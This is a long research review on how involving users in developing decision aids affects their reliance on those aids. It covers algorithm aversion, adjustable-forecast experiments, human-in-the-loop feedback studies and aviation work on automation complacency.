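Involving users in development can make the aid worse or make users less likely to catch its errors. Both problems lead users to accept more wrong advice, so they can look the same to an observer. The invented figures below are for a yes/no task in which users accept 70% of correct advice in every scenario.

| | Accuracy of the aid | Share of wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted in 1,000 decisions | Accuracy of final decisions |
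|---|---|---|---|---|
| No involvement | 80% | 50% | 100 | 66% |
| Users make the aid worse | 70% | 50% | 150 | 64% |
| Users accept more errors | 80% | 70% | 140 | 62% |
| Both | 70% | 70% | 210 | 58% |

In the second row, users are as alert as before, but they let through 50 more errors because the aid makes 100 more. Someone who counted only the errors let through would conclude that users had become less vigilant, and might send them for training when they needed a better model. In the third row, the aid is unchanged but users have become less critical, so replacing the model would not address the problem.

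In the experiments where users chose a model or its inputs, accuracy fell partly because users chose poorly. The reported averages do not show how much more accuracy was lost because users then failed to correct the bad forecasts. The Tetris study avoids this problem by keeping the AI's performance nearly constant, but it measured only attitudes. Kornowicz and Thommes held the aid fixed and recorded what people did, and they found that a choice with no real effect left reliance about the same. This counts against the simplest version of the inflation view, because an illusion of control should not require any real control. However, their participants did no work on the model, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of ownership or effort.

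Damage to the aid is easier to prevent than inflated trust. Developers could let users choose only among models that have already passed a test. Users who picked a nearly optimal model did very well in Lawrence and colleagues' experiment, so a short list of good models might keep most of the benefit of choice. It might not if the people who recognised a good model were already better forecasters. The list would not reduce inflated trust, because users would still have made a choice and put in work, which would give them the same reasons to think well of the result.

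A rise in trust is also not always harmful. In that experiment, the users who had no say in the design knew that the system had picked the best model for them, but they still changed more than a third of its forecasts. If having a say had only stopped them from making good forecasts worse, their greater trust in the system would have been justified.

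## The view that involvement cures underuse

A third group of researchers sees underreliance as a bigger problem than overreliance, so they count it as a gain when involvement makes people follow an aid more. Their main worry is that people overrule good forecasts, as the users with no say in Lawrence and colleagues' experiment may have done. They start from evidence that statistical formulas have predicted better than people in fields from medical diagnosis to reoffending by released prisoners. Many professionals still ignore such formulas. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists in which only 31% used algorithms to make clinical predictions.

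### Why people reject good algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after experiments in which people had to commit to either an algorithm's forecasts or human ones. Most people chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its performance. Those who had watched it make imperfect forecasts were much more likely to choose the human forecasts, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. Dietvorst's dissertation, *Algorithm Aversion*, adds that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. These findings are a problem for the calibration view, which assumes that people learn something useful from an aid's errors, because participants mostly learned to avoid the aid.

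One explanation is that people expect algorithms to make mistakes but believe that a human could, in principle, get everything right. If so, they might accept an imperfect algorithm as long as they can step in when they suspect an error. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a 2020 review by Burton and colleagues that lists five causes of algorithm aversion, including a lack of perceived control, false expectations and a lack of incentives. Giving users a say in the design would do little about the lack of incentives.

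However, involvement can cure underuse only where people would otherwise underuse the aid, and algorithm aversion is not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and they point to the popularity of services such as Google Search and Netflix. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, had people evaluate answers to economic questions and found no systematic preference for answers from humans.

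### Letting people adjust a forecast

In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to use a model they knew to be imperfect if they had a little control over its forecasts. In the first experiment, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 American high-school students on a maths test. They had nine facts about each student and knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before starting, they chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

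The amount of control people had over the model hardly affected how often they chose it. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. People allowed the full 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 5 on average.

In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who could not, because more of them used the model. Their adjustments often made its forecasts worse, but Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this may be worth accepting to get more people to use it.

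A third experiment looked at people's choices after they had used the model. In a first round of ten forecasts, some of the 818 participants had to use the model unaltered, while others could adjust it. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for a second round. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to do so in the first round. The group that had been able to adjust the model also thought more highly of its accuracy relative to their own.

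Everyone had the same model, so this is close to what the inflation view would predict. However, the higher opinion was justified. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while people who used the model unaltered were off by 18.2. Another explanation for part of the gap is that the people who had to use the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no chance to find out how poor their forecasts would have been.

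Giving people control over forecasts may not address a problem specific to algorithms. In one experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share of people choosing an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike committing to any outside source unless they can adjust its forecasts.

### A replication with bicycle rentals

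In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in a preregistered study. Their 280 participants predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour from data such as the temperature and time of day. They knew that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. The average error fell from 128.3 bicycles to 109.5. It was 100.0 in another group, where everyone saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely.

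These figures allow a rough estimate of where the improvement came from. If people who used the model's forecasts unaltered were off by 80 bicycles, those in the same group who rejected the model must have been off by about 179. If the people who rejected the adjustable model did equally badly, those who accepted it were off by about 85, slightly more than the model alone. On these assumptions, the whole improvement came from fewer people working without the model, and the adjustments made by those who accepted it slightly reduced it.

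Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful about the adjustments. They report that 68 participants beat the model and that 67 of them had access to its predictions, and they suggest that this access helped people find and correct the model's shortcomings. But about 165 people could change the model's forecasts, and over only 20 forecasts, small random changes would beat the model nearly half the time. The count is therefore weak evidence that anyone recognised the model's mistakes.

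The experiment also tested whether people would use the model more if they could see how it worked. Half the participants saw graphs of how each factor raised or lowered the forecast. Of these, 63.9% chose the model, against 60.2% of those who did not see the graphs. Their average error was also slightly lower (108.8 against 115.9). Neither difference was statistically significant, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect this small reliably, so a modest benefit remains possible. They also did not check whether people had studied the graphs. Still, control increased use among people who had no insight into the model, which suggests that control does not work by teaching people about the model.

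### Having a say in the design

Helping to develop an aid is very different from adjusting a finished forecast, and the evidence on development is more mixed. In the experiments by Gubaydullina and colleagues and by Cheng and Chouldechova, letting people influence a model's inputs made no clear difference to how many people used it. Cheng and Chouldechova's earlier account of their work, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), concludes that involving users does not always lead them to rely on a model more.

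They also only partly confirmed the better-known effect when they repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control with participants from the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Together with Bohlen and colleagues' clear replication, this suggests that the effect is real but less dependable than it appeared from the original figures.

Customisation may not improve people's opinion of an aid either. In a conference poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) report that being able to customise a decision aid had no significant effect on trust, while previous experience lowered it. This result concerns stated trust rather than use, so it does not contradict the findings on how many people choose a model. It is harder to reconcile with Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, in which people who could adjust the model had more confidence in it relative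 to their confidence in themselves.

Organisations that want staff to use an aid more may have options besides involving them in its development. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on all kinds of remedies for algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, at 0.55. One approach the paper recommends for further testing is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, which doesn't require involving users in development.

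### A field experiment with vending machines

Kohei Kawaguchi studied this question at a company that runs drinks machines in the Tokyo area. An algorithm recommended which products to stock in each machine, then updated its estimates from the week's sales. It increased revenue in a simulation but not in the field, because workers on average did not follow it, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but they said following the advice meant too much extra work. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, describes this as a gap between an algorithm's nominal and actual performance.

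Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. This made them slightly more willing to follow it. According to an earlier summary by HKUST (2022), the best-performing workers had been especially likely to ignore the advice, but they became more likely than others to follow it once the algorithm included workers' predictions. The summary recommends involving workers in the design, particularly to win over high performers.

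This comes closer to real involvement than most laboratory studies, since workers' knowledge entered the aid. But it also makes the result harder to interpret, because an algorithm that starts from a worker's predictions will tend to recommend what that worker would have stocked anyway. A worker who agrees with it may therefore not be deferring to it. The same is true of the users who chose their own model in Lawrence and colleagues' experiment.

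The high performers may also have been right to ignore the algorithm. The promised gain came from a simulation, and they may have known things about their machines that the algorithm did not account for. *Algorithm-augmented work and domain experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2021) offers some support for the underuse view. In that study, the most experienced workers were the best able to complement an algorithmic tool, but they rejected its advice because they felt more accountable for any unintended consequences. A say in the design might not change that, and could even make them feel more responsible.

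### More use and less accuracy

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same student-ranking task but changed the alternative to the algorithm's forecasts, offering its 292 participants in Switzerland another person's forecasts. The two sets were chosen to be almost identical, and participants knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. People who had to submit the forecast unchanged picked the algorithm 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the forecast raised this by 7 percentage points, so control increased uptake even though participants were not averse to the algorithm.

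But being able to make changes also made people's final forecasts slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4 for those who could not. People who could make changes were still more confident in their forecasts, at 48 on a 100-point scale compared with 41.

Participants were also less likely to correct the least accurate forecasts. They changed 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. When they changed a forecast, they moved the worst ones by 9.6 percentiles on average and the others by 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed to act as an "emergency brake". However, participants had only the same nine facts as the algorithm and received no feedback, so they could not tell when a student had done far better than those facts would suggest. A nurse who can examine the patient has a better chance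 of noticing that a decision aid is wrong.

Control improved accuracy in two of these studies and reduced it in the other, probably because of what people would have done without it. Dietvorst's and Bohlen's participants would often have used their own forecasts, which were much worse than the model's, so the extra uptake outweighed any harm from their adjustments. Sele and Chugunova's participants would have used an equally good forecast from someone else, so extra uptake brought no gain to offset the harm. The first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment fits this explanation. Nobody could opt out of the model, and people who had to use it unaltered did better than people who could change it freely. A hospital that already requires its nurses to follow an aid should therefore not expect accuracy to improve just because they can adjust it, although they may be happier with it.

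### When following more advice is an improvement

The underuse view is right when the aid is more accurate than the user on the cases at hand, but an aid that is more accurate on average can still be worse on some cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aid is right in 85% of 900 ordinary cases and a nurse in 70%, while in 100 unusual cases the aid is right 30% of the time and the nurse 60%. On her own, the nurse makes 690 correct decisions out of 1,000. If involvement persuades her to follow the aid every time, she makes 795, gaining 135 on the ordinary cases and losing 30 on the unusual ones. If she followed the aid only on the ordinary cases, she would make 825.

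The experiments on adjustable forecasts seldom show which of these things happened. Most measure a single choice that people made before seeing any of the model's forecasts. Numerical forecasts are also nearly always wrong by some amount, so researchers can't simply count the share of wrong advice that people accepted. They have to check whether people changed bad forecasts more than good ones, as Sele and Chugunova did. Uptake alone cannot show whether designers have met the goal Solomon (2015) sets in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, which is to help users accept good recommendations and ignore poor ones.

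Researchers who worry about underuse can reply that rejecting good advice also does harm. A patient may die if a nurse dismisses a true sepsis alarm, and in the invented example, refusing the aid altogether loses 135 correct decisions and saves 30. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* argues that failing to use superior tools in hospitals and schools already does harm. It also gives a reason to doubt that users can pick out the bad advice, which is that anyone who could systematically predict an algorithm's mistakes could use that knowledge to improve the algorithm.

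That argument is persuasive for the student and bicycle tasks, where people and the model had the same information. It is weaker on a ward, where a nurse may notice that a patient looks grey or seems confused before anyone has recorded it. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm does not. If token control let the nurse move a patient's risk score by only two points, she might be more willing to use the model, but she could not correct a serious mistake she had noticed.

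## Whether taking part changes the response to wrong advice

Of the three views, only the calibration view predicts that people who took part will accept less wrong advice than people who didn't, and at least as much correct advice. An experiment can therefore test this view quite directly by counting how often people accept wrong advice and correct advice separately.

Four research teams have run machine-learning experiments that come close to testing this question. Their participants corrected a system's mistakes, gave it information, chose who would shape it, or only heard that people had trained it. Only one team compared how much wrong advice people accepted when they were more or less involved.

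### Correcting a system's mistakes

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) told 153 online workers that an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces in 90 photographs. The researchers had in fact drawn the boxes by hand and made mistakes in 18 of the photographs, by missing a face or boxing something else. Every participant marked the system's result for each photograph as right or wrong. Half of the experimental groups also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections after each round of 30 photographs. A 45-second pause between rounds made this more believable. The other participants heard only that their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

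The researchers had decided beforehand whether the system's accuracy would rise from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stay at 80%, or fall from 90% to 70%. They expected people to feel invested in the system and trust it more if their corrections seemed to work. Earlier studies of human teams had found that people trust a leader who considers their input, and lose trust when their input has no effect.

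People who made corrections rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it improved. The differences were statistically significant but small, with correction accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. These people could still tell whether the system was getting better or worse, and correcting mistakes had no detectable effect on how well they did so.

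Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them more memorable. Suppose (with invented times) that a participant takes 3 seconds to confirm the system's output on a photograph it got right and 12 seconds to correct one it got wrong. The 72 photographs it got right then take 216 seconds in total, and so do the 18 it got wrong, so the participant spends half the session on a fifth of the photographs. Anyone who later judges the system by what comes to mind will probably underrate it. Participants may also have resented the extra work, and the experiment can't separate the effect of annoyance from that of memory.

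The participants who knew the system's mistakes best had the lower opinion of it, even though everyone saw the same number of mistakes. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in people who had watched a good model make mistakes. It is miscalibration, but not the kind that proponents of the inflation view worry about.

It is less clear how these participants would have responded to wrong advice, because they made no decisions with the system's help. Their right-or-wrong answers for each photograph come close to measuring discrimination, but the researchers reported using them only to exclude four careless participants. Faces are also so easy to see that most people would have scored well whether or not they made corrections.

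If the link between trust and behaviour that Srinivasan and Thomason found also holds between groups, users who correct errors will afterwards accept less advice, both wrong and right. Rejecting right advice can also do harm. Honeycutt and colleagues mention train operators who disabled alarms they distrusted, after which accidents increased.

In the 2020 experiment, people who made corrections also believed the system was learning from them, so either making corrections or holding that belief could have lowered their trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They kept the data from two of the original groups and added two new ones, so that some people made corrections without expecting the system to learn, and others expected it to learn from their right-or-wrong answers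 alone. All 107 participants saw a system that was right 80% of the time.

Believing that the system was learning had no detectable effect. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the system had got worse, but the difference in their estimates of its accuracy just missed statistical significance, and trust did not differ significantly, although the abstract states that corrective feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Half the groups came from the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication, and the evidence that correcting errors lowers trust still comes mainly from the 2020 result.

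The 2026 paper also includes two experiments with text, in which a simple model classified 45 textbook passages as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that most influenced each classification. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the highlighted words, and some also replaced the words with their own choices. Giving more feedback did not significantly change trust or perceived accuracy among 144 online workers and 94 computer-science students.

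Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the choice of the best five words is partly a matter of opinion. Users may feel that changing the words teaches the system to think as they do, whereas redrawing a box only fixes an obvious mistake. They acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment. Gomez, Unberath and Huang also cite some evidence against the idea, a 2020 study by Smith-Renner and others in which giving feedback on a text model's features lowered people's opinion of its accuracy.

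Another explanation is that people may have remembered the model's mistakes better in the photograph task, where only mistakes required extra work. In the text task, people rated words for every passage, and those who edited the words apparently did so whether the model was right or wrong, so its mistakes may have stood out less. A researcher could test this by having people do equal work on photographs the model got right, for instance by redrawing boxes that were already correct.

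The text experiments also came close to testing the calibration view properly. The researchers had deliberately made the model wrongly treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. Someone who edited the model's word lists could have learned this and distrusted it on passages containing those words, while trusting it elsewhere. But the researchers asked for overall ratings, which can't show whether anyone did. The ratings also didn't follow the models' real accuracy, which stayed at 80% in all three of the 2026 experiments. Participants as a whole thought the face detector was getting worse and the text model better.

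### Giving the system information

People who contribute to an answer before they see it seem to react the opposite way. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023) asked 28 people from a university community to identify 24 uncommon birds with an AI's help. In a preliminary test, the participants recognised fewer than one in five birds on average.

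For eight of the photographs, participants looked at the bird and then asked the AI to name it. For another eight, they first had to describe at least three features, such as the colour or pattern of a body part, which the AI supposedly used to reach its answer. For the remaining eight, the AI also suggested which features to describe. After each answer, participants said whether they agreed ("Yes", "No" or "Not sure"). The AI's answers were fixed in advance, so the descriptions did not affect them. In each set of eight, five answers were right and three were wrong.

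Participants agreed with 76 of 224 suggestions when they had described nothing, 112 when they had described the bird, and 108 when the AI had guided the description. The paper separates right from wrong suggestions only for the last two cases. For the first, its statistical model implies that people accepted about a third of the right suggestions and about a third of the wrong ones.

| What participants did first | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Discrimination |
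|---|---|---|---|
| Only looked at the bird | about a third (estimate) | about a third (estimate) | about zero |
| Described the bird | 71 of 140 (51%) | 41 of 84 (49%) | 2 points |
| Described it with the AI's guidance | 66 of 140 (47%) | 42 of 84 (50%) | −3 points |

Contributing made people agree more with the AI, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Participants rejected fewer right suggestions, which Gomez and colleagues see as partial support for their hypothesis that involvement helps people know when to trust an AI, but they also accepted more wrong suggestions, by a similar amount. With the unguided description, the increase in accepted wrong suggestions just missed statistical significance, probably because each condition had only 84 wrong suggestions, compared with 140 right ones.

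People who worry about underuse could still call this a success, because the AI was right more often than not, so agreeing with it more often was a good policy. Participants who described the bird unaided responded appropriately (accepting a right suggestion or declining a wrong one) 114 times out of 224, compared with roughly 100 times when they had described nothing. Accepting every suggestion would have been appropriate 140 times.

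However, the answer options make the result harder to interpret. Participants answered "No" only 5 times in 672, and the researchers counted "Not sure" as disagreement, so contributing mostly moved people from "Not sure" to "Yes". If participants had been forced to name a bird, as a nurse is forced to call the physician or not, most of those who were unsure would presumably have accepted the AI's suggestion because they had no better answer. The difference between the conditions might then have been much smaller.

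These participants could not have discriminated much between right and wrong suggestions, however they had been involved, because they couldn't recognise the birds, the birds' names did not describe their appearance, and nobody told them which suggestions were wrong. A nurse who describes a patient's symptoms to a sepsis model at least knows what sepsis looks like. The experiment shows that contributing can raise agreement without improving discrimination, but it provides little evidence about people who know enough to spot an error.

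It also shows that a trust questionnaire can be misleading. Average trust in the AI's suggestions was 3.43 out of 5 when participants only looked at the bird, and 3.64 and 3.75 when they described it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Their sense of working as a team with the AI rose much more, from 2.36 to 3.21 and 3.71, and three-quarters said they would prefer the guided version in future. A developer who measured only trust would have missed a large change in behaviour, and participants accepted half of the wrong suggestions in the version that most of them preferred.

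### Choosing who shapes the model, or only hearing about it

*Human Integration in AI* (Kornowicz, 2025) distinguishes involving the decision-maker in development from involving other people, such as experts. Kornowicz and Thommes's experiment on heart disease and football tested a weak form of both. Even the participants who had a choice read that the selection of the AI's six facts depended "indirectly" on them.

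Neither the supposed source of the facts nor the chance to choose it detectably changed how often people switched to the AI's answer. The published version of the study covers 2,669 disagreements with the AI. By a rough estimate from those data, having a choice raised switching by about 3 percentage points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 9. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

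Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that the information about who picked the facts may have been too subtle. Participants could see the six facts on the screen and judge whether they were sensible, so they had little reason to care who had picked them. Their confidence in their own first answer mattered more. Each 10-point drop in confidence on a 100-point scale made them about 5 percentage points more likely to switch.

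Participants got no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn when the AI was likely to be wrong. This may be why they barely distinguished its right advice from its wrong advice. The paper does not show whether people with a choice were any better at this than people without one.

Kluy, Deml and Roesler studied people who had no part in developing the AI system they used. In their preliminary study, presented in the conference poster *From Input to Interaction*, 122 people without AI expertise looked for an odd image in a set with the system's help. Some had read that humans were heavily involved in training the system, and others that humans had little involvement. Participants rated the system's trustworthiness after reading the description and again after using the system.

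Reading about human involvement made the system seem more trustworthy at first, but the effect disappeared with use. The poster's headline result is that these participants also depended on the system more. The description may have influenced their behaviour for longer than it influenced their opinions, but the poster's text gives no effect sizes and does not specify whether the extra dependence was on right or wrong advice. The conclusion is more cautious than the headline, and suggests that the content of such a description may not matter for perceived trustworthiness.

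The system apparently made four errors in 40 trials, missing two odd images and reporting two that weren't there. 79% of participants overruled it on at least one miss, and 70% on at least one false alarm. Many people were evidently checking for themselves, though one said they had essentially just followed the AI. These figures cover all participants, so they don't show whether hearing about human trainers made people less likely to catch a mistake. If the poster's final version splits the figures by description, that would be a useful test of the mildest form of the inflation view.

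### Why the results point in different directions

These experiments are consistent if different kinds of involvement have different effects. People who correct a system see one confirmed mistake after another, which seems to lower their opinion of the whole system. Contributing to an answer does not require seeing confirmed mistakes. The participants who described birds never learned which suggestions were wrong, and each suggestion seemed to follow from features they had seen themselves. They could easily have assumed that the AI's conclusion was accurate because their description was. Hearing that other people trained a system gives users only a weak reason to expect it to be good, and they can judge the system for themselves as soon as they start using it.

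The mock-training study fits this explanation. Its participants also drew boxes around objects in images, and they thought better of the driving assistant for which they had both chosen the objects and drawn the boxes. But they drew the boxes before the assistant produced anything, so they had no errors to remember. Drawing boxes is about equally tedious in both experiments, which suggests annoyance at the work doesn't fully explain why the people correcting the face detector lost trust. The comparison is loose because the researchers asked different questions and used different images.

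Putting work into something doesn't reliably make people feel ownership of it either. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) tested habit-change apps that an AI generated for each participant. People felt more ownership of an app when the AI had tailored it to their profile. Letting them shape the app themselves increased mental demand and lowered their sense of ownership. The apps were not decision aids, and the study didn't test how people responded to bad advice from them. Still, the result is some evidence against the version of the inflation view in which effort makes people attached to an aid.

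Real projects usually mix these activities. A nurse on a sepsis team might spend one week marking false alerts and the next proposing new inputs for the model. If the experimental results hold in practice, the first task would make her more suspicious of the model and the second more willing to agree with it. Her overall attitude would depend on how much time she spent on each. The order could also matter. Developers often ask for users' ideas early and show them errors only in testing, if at all.

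Neither shift makes her better at telling false alerts from true ones, which is the improvement the calibration view predicts. None of these experiments found that improvement, but they were unlikely to. The participants who could easily see errors were not using the system to make decisions, and those who were making decisions got no feedback or knew little about the subject.

These experiments also differ from real involvement because participants had only the impression of influence. In the face-detection, text, bird and heart-disease experiments, the researchers kept the system's output the same whatever participants did. This was sensible, since people might otherwise have trusted the system more simply because they had improved it. But some participants may have sensed that they had no influence. The people who described birds got the same answer however many details they added, and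 the people correcting a face detector that stayed at 80% were less convinced that it was using their corrections properly than those who saw it improve.

### The missing experiment

In a decisive experiment, researchers would give randomly chosen people real influence over an aid and later test everyone, chosen or not, on advice they know to be wrong. Random choice matters because people who volunteer for design work may already be more enthusiastic or more knowledgeable than their colleagues. If more nurses volunteered than a hospital had places for, it could fairly easily choose among them by drawing lots.

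If nurses have real influence over their aid and improve it, they will have good reason to trust it more, which is the problem the researchers above avoided. One solution is to have several small teams each shape their own version, then give each version to both its team and a matched group of nurses who took no part. Because both groups would use the same aid, its quality could not explain any later difference between them. Another group should spend the same number of hours practising on difficult cases without doing any design work, to separate the benefit of failure testing from that of involvement.

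The test should come after several months of ordinary use. The experiments on correcting errors lasted less than half an hour on average, and participants gave their opinions straight afterwards, while any memory of the mistakes was fresh. Kluy and colleagues' result suggests that at least some effects on attitude fade quickly. Knowledge of a particular weakness might outlast a general feeling of trust or suspicion. If so, a delayed test would favour the calibration view.

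For safety, the nurses would work through recorded cases rather than real patients, in the usual two-step format. Some of the wrong advice should contain faults the team met during development, and some should contain faults that are new to everyone. A nurse who rejects only the familiar kind has learned a list of faults, which is less useful than being able to recognise faults nobody anticipated.

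The researchers should also ask whether the nurse thinks the advice is right. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination", but a person can recognize wrong advice without acting on that judgment. A nurse may suspect that an alert is false and still call the physician, because she would have to justify ignoring it. More involvement in design wouldn't necessarily help her, but a change in hospital policy might.

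*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on a different subject, shows why the test must include right advice too. It compared ways of presenting advice from a model that was right 75% of the time. Participants accepted right advice more often with one presentation than with another (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.6% versus 56.2%). Discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, was therefore similar for both presentations, at 12.8 and 11.6 percentage points.

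The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose nurses who took no part accept 50% of the wrong advice and nurses who took part accept 40%. If each nurse sees ten pieces of wrong advice, and each nurse's responses are moderately correlated (0.2), the experiment would need about 110 nurses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if members of the same team came to think alike. The bird experiment, by comparison, had 28 people who each saw three wrong suggestions per condition.

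That size conflicts with giving participants real influence, because 110 nurses can't all have much say in one aid. If they worked in teams of five, the study would need 22 versions of the aid. Building that many would have been too expensive when a model took months to build, but it is more realistic for aids that users can shape by choosing inputs, setting thresholds or writing instructions for a language model.

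## Whether familiarity corrects trust or breeds complacency: evidence from aviation

Nurses who help build a sepsis model encounter it earlier than their colleagues, see more of its output, and then use it every day. If involvement changes how they respond to wrong advice, some of the change may come from this familiarity. Anyone who used the model for long enough would then show that part of the change, even without helping to build it.

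Aviation researchers have studied familiarity for decades, because pilots spend thousands of hours with automation that almost always works. They distinguish omission errors, in which a user misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a user follows a wrong warning or recommendation. Both are forms of overreliance. Omission errors count because users normally take an aid's silence to mean that all is well.

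### The complacency loop

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe how users could come to stop checking a reliable aid. Each piece of good advice makes the user trust the aid a little more and check it a little less carefully. Because the aid is usually right, checking less usually does no harm, so the habit grows stronger. A failure lowers trust and makes the user check again, but failures are rarer with a more reliable aid.

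Users who check less also see fewer of the failures that would correct the habit. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 pieces of advice and 20 are wrong. A nurse who checks all of them finds 20 errors and concludes that the aid is right 98% of the time. A nurse who checks a random quarter finds about five. Unless she later hears about the other 15, she may assume the unchecked advice was correct and conclude that the aid is right 99.5% of the time, which gives her even less reason to check. More months of the same experience would make her more confident in the wrong figure.

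Some reduction in checking is sensible. If a check takes a minute and an uncaught error wastes an hour, checking everything saves time only when more than one piece of advice in 60 is wrong. By that standard, someone who stops checking an aid that is wrong one time in 200 is not complacent. Checking is worthwhile at lower error rates when an uncaught error could kill a patient or bring down an aircraft.

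### Watching gauges in a simulated cockpit

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The 40 participants flew a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully an experiment of this design with 24 adults.

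Each ten-minute block of that experiment included 16 faults, each of which moved the pointer on one of four gauges away from its normal position. When the software failed to correct a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. In one group, the software corrected 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 of the 16 for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between these two rates from block to block.

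The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later one. After the fourth block, people with variable software caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the rate stayed low among people with constant software. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off, so it missed every fault. The constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group. Both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help, so the difference did not come from ability.

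These results only partly fit the loop. People whose software missed seven faults in every block were no more alert than people whose software missed two, although they had far more failures to learn from. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter. They drew on Ellen Langer, the psychologist who described the illusion of control, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that encountering it again in the same way reinforces that view.

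Participants in the simulation also had little chance to notice their own lapses. If both the software and the participant missed a fault, the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds, and the software's "OK" light stayed on throughout. A participant who was looking elsewhere would never have known about the fault. That may be why unreliable software did not make people more watchful, but it cannot explain why the variable group did better, since the faults they missed disappeared in the same way.

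Langer's idea has an implication for design teams. People involved in development often see several versions of an aid, some much worse than others, while colleagues who join at the launch see only a stable product. The first group is more like the people with variable software. If early impressions last, people involved in development might stay more alert, but nobody in this experiment went on to use a finished product for months.

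The effect depended on people having other work to do. When monitoring was the only task, the 1993 participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers told people to concentrate on steering and fuel but also to supervise the software, so some of the neglect may have been a reasonable reading of the instructions. A nurse with six patients is under similar pressure to concentrate on other work.

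Having only one task does not always protect people, however. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single tasks such as looking for cancer on scans. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that the same review found that the difficulty of verifying the automation matters more than the number of tasks. A radiologist can look directly at a tumour and miss it, whereas anyone who looks at a gauge can see that its pointer is in the wrong place.

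### Overreliance without much trust

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, found heavy overreliance among people who trusted their aid too little, whereas the loop suggests that people stop checking because they come to trust the aid. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, in which they followed a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and responded to gauges. Half had an aid that told them when to respond and how. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were.

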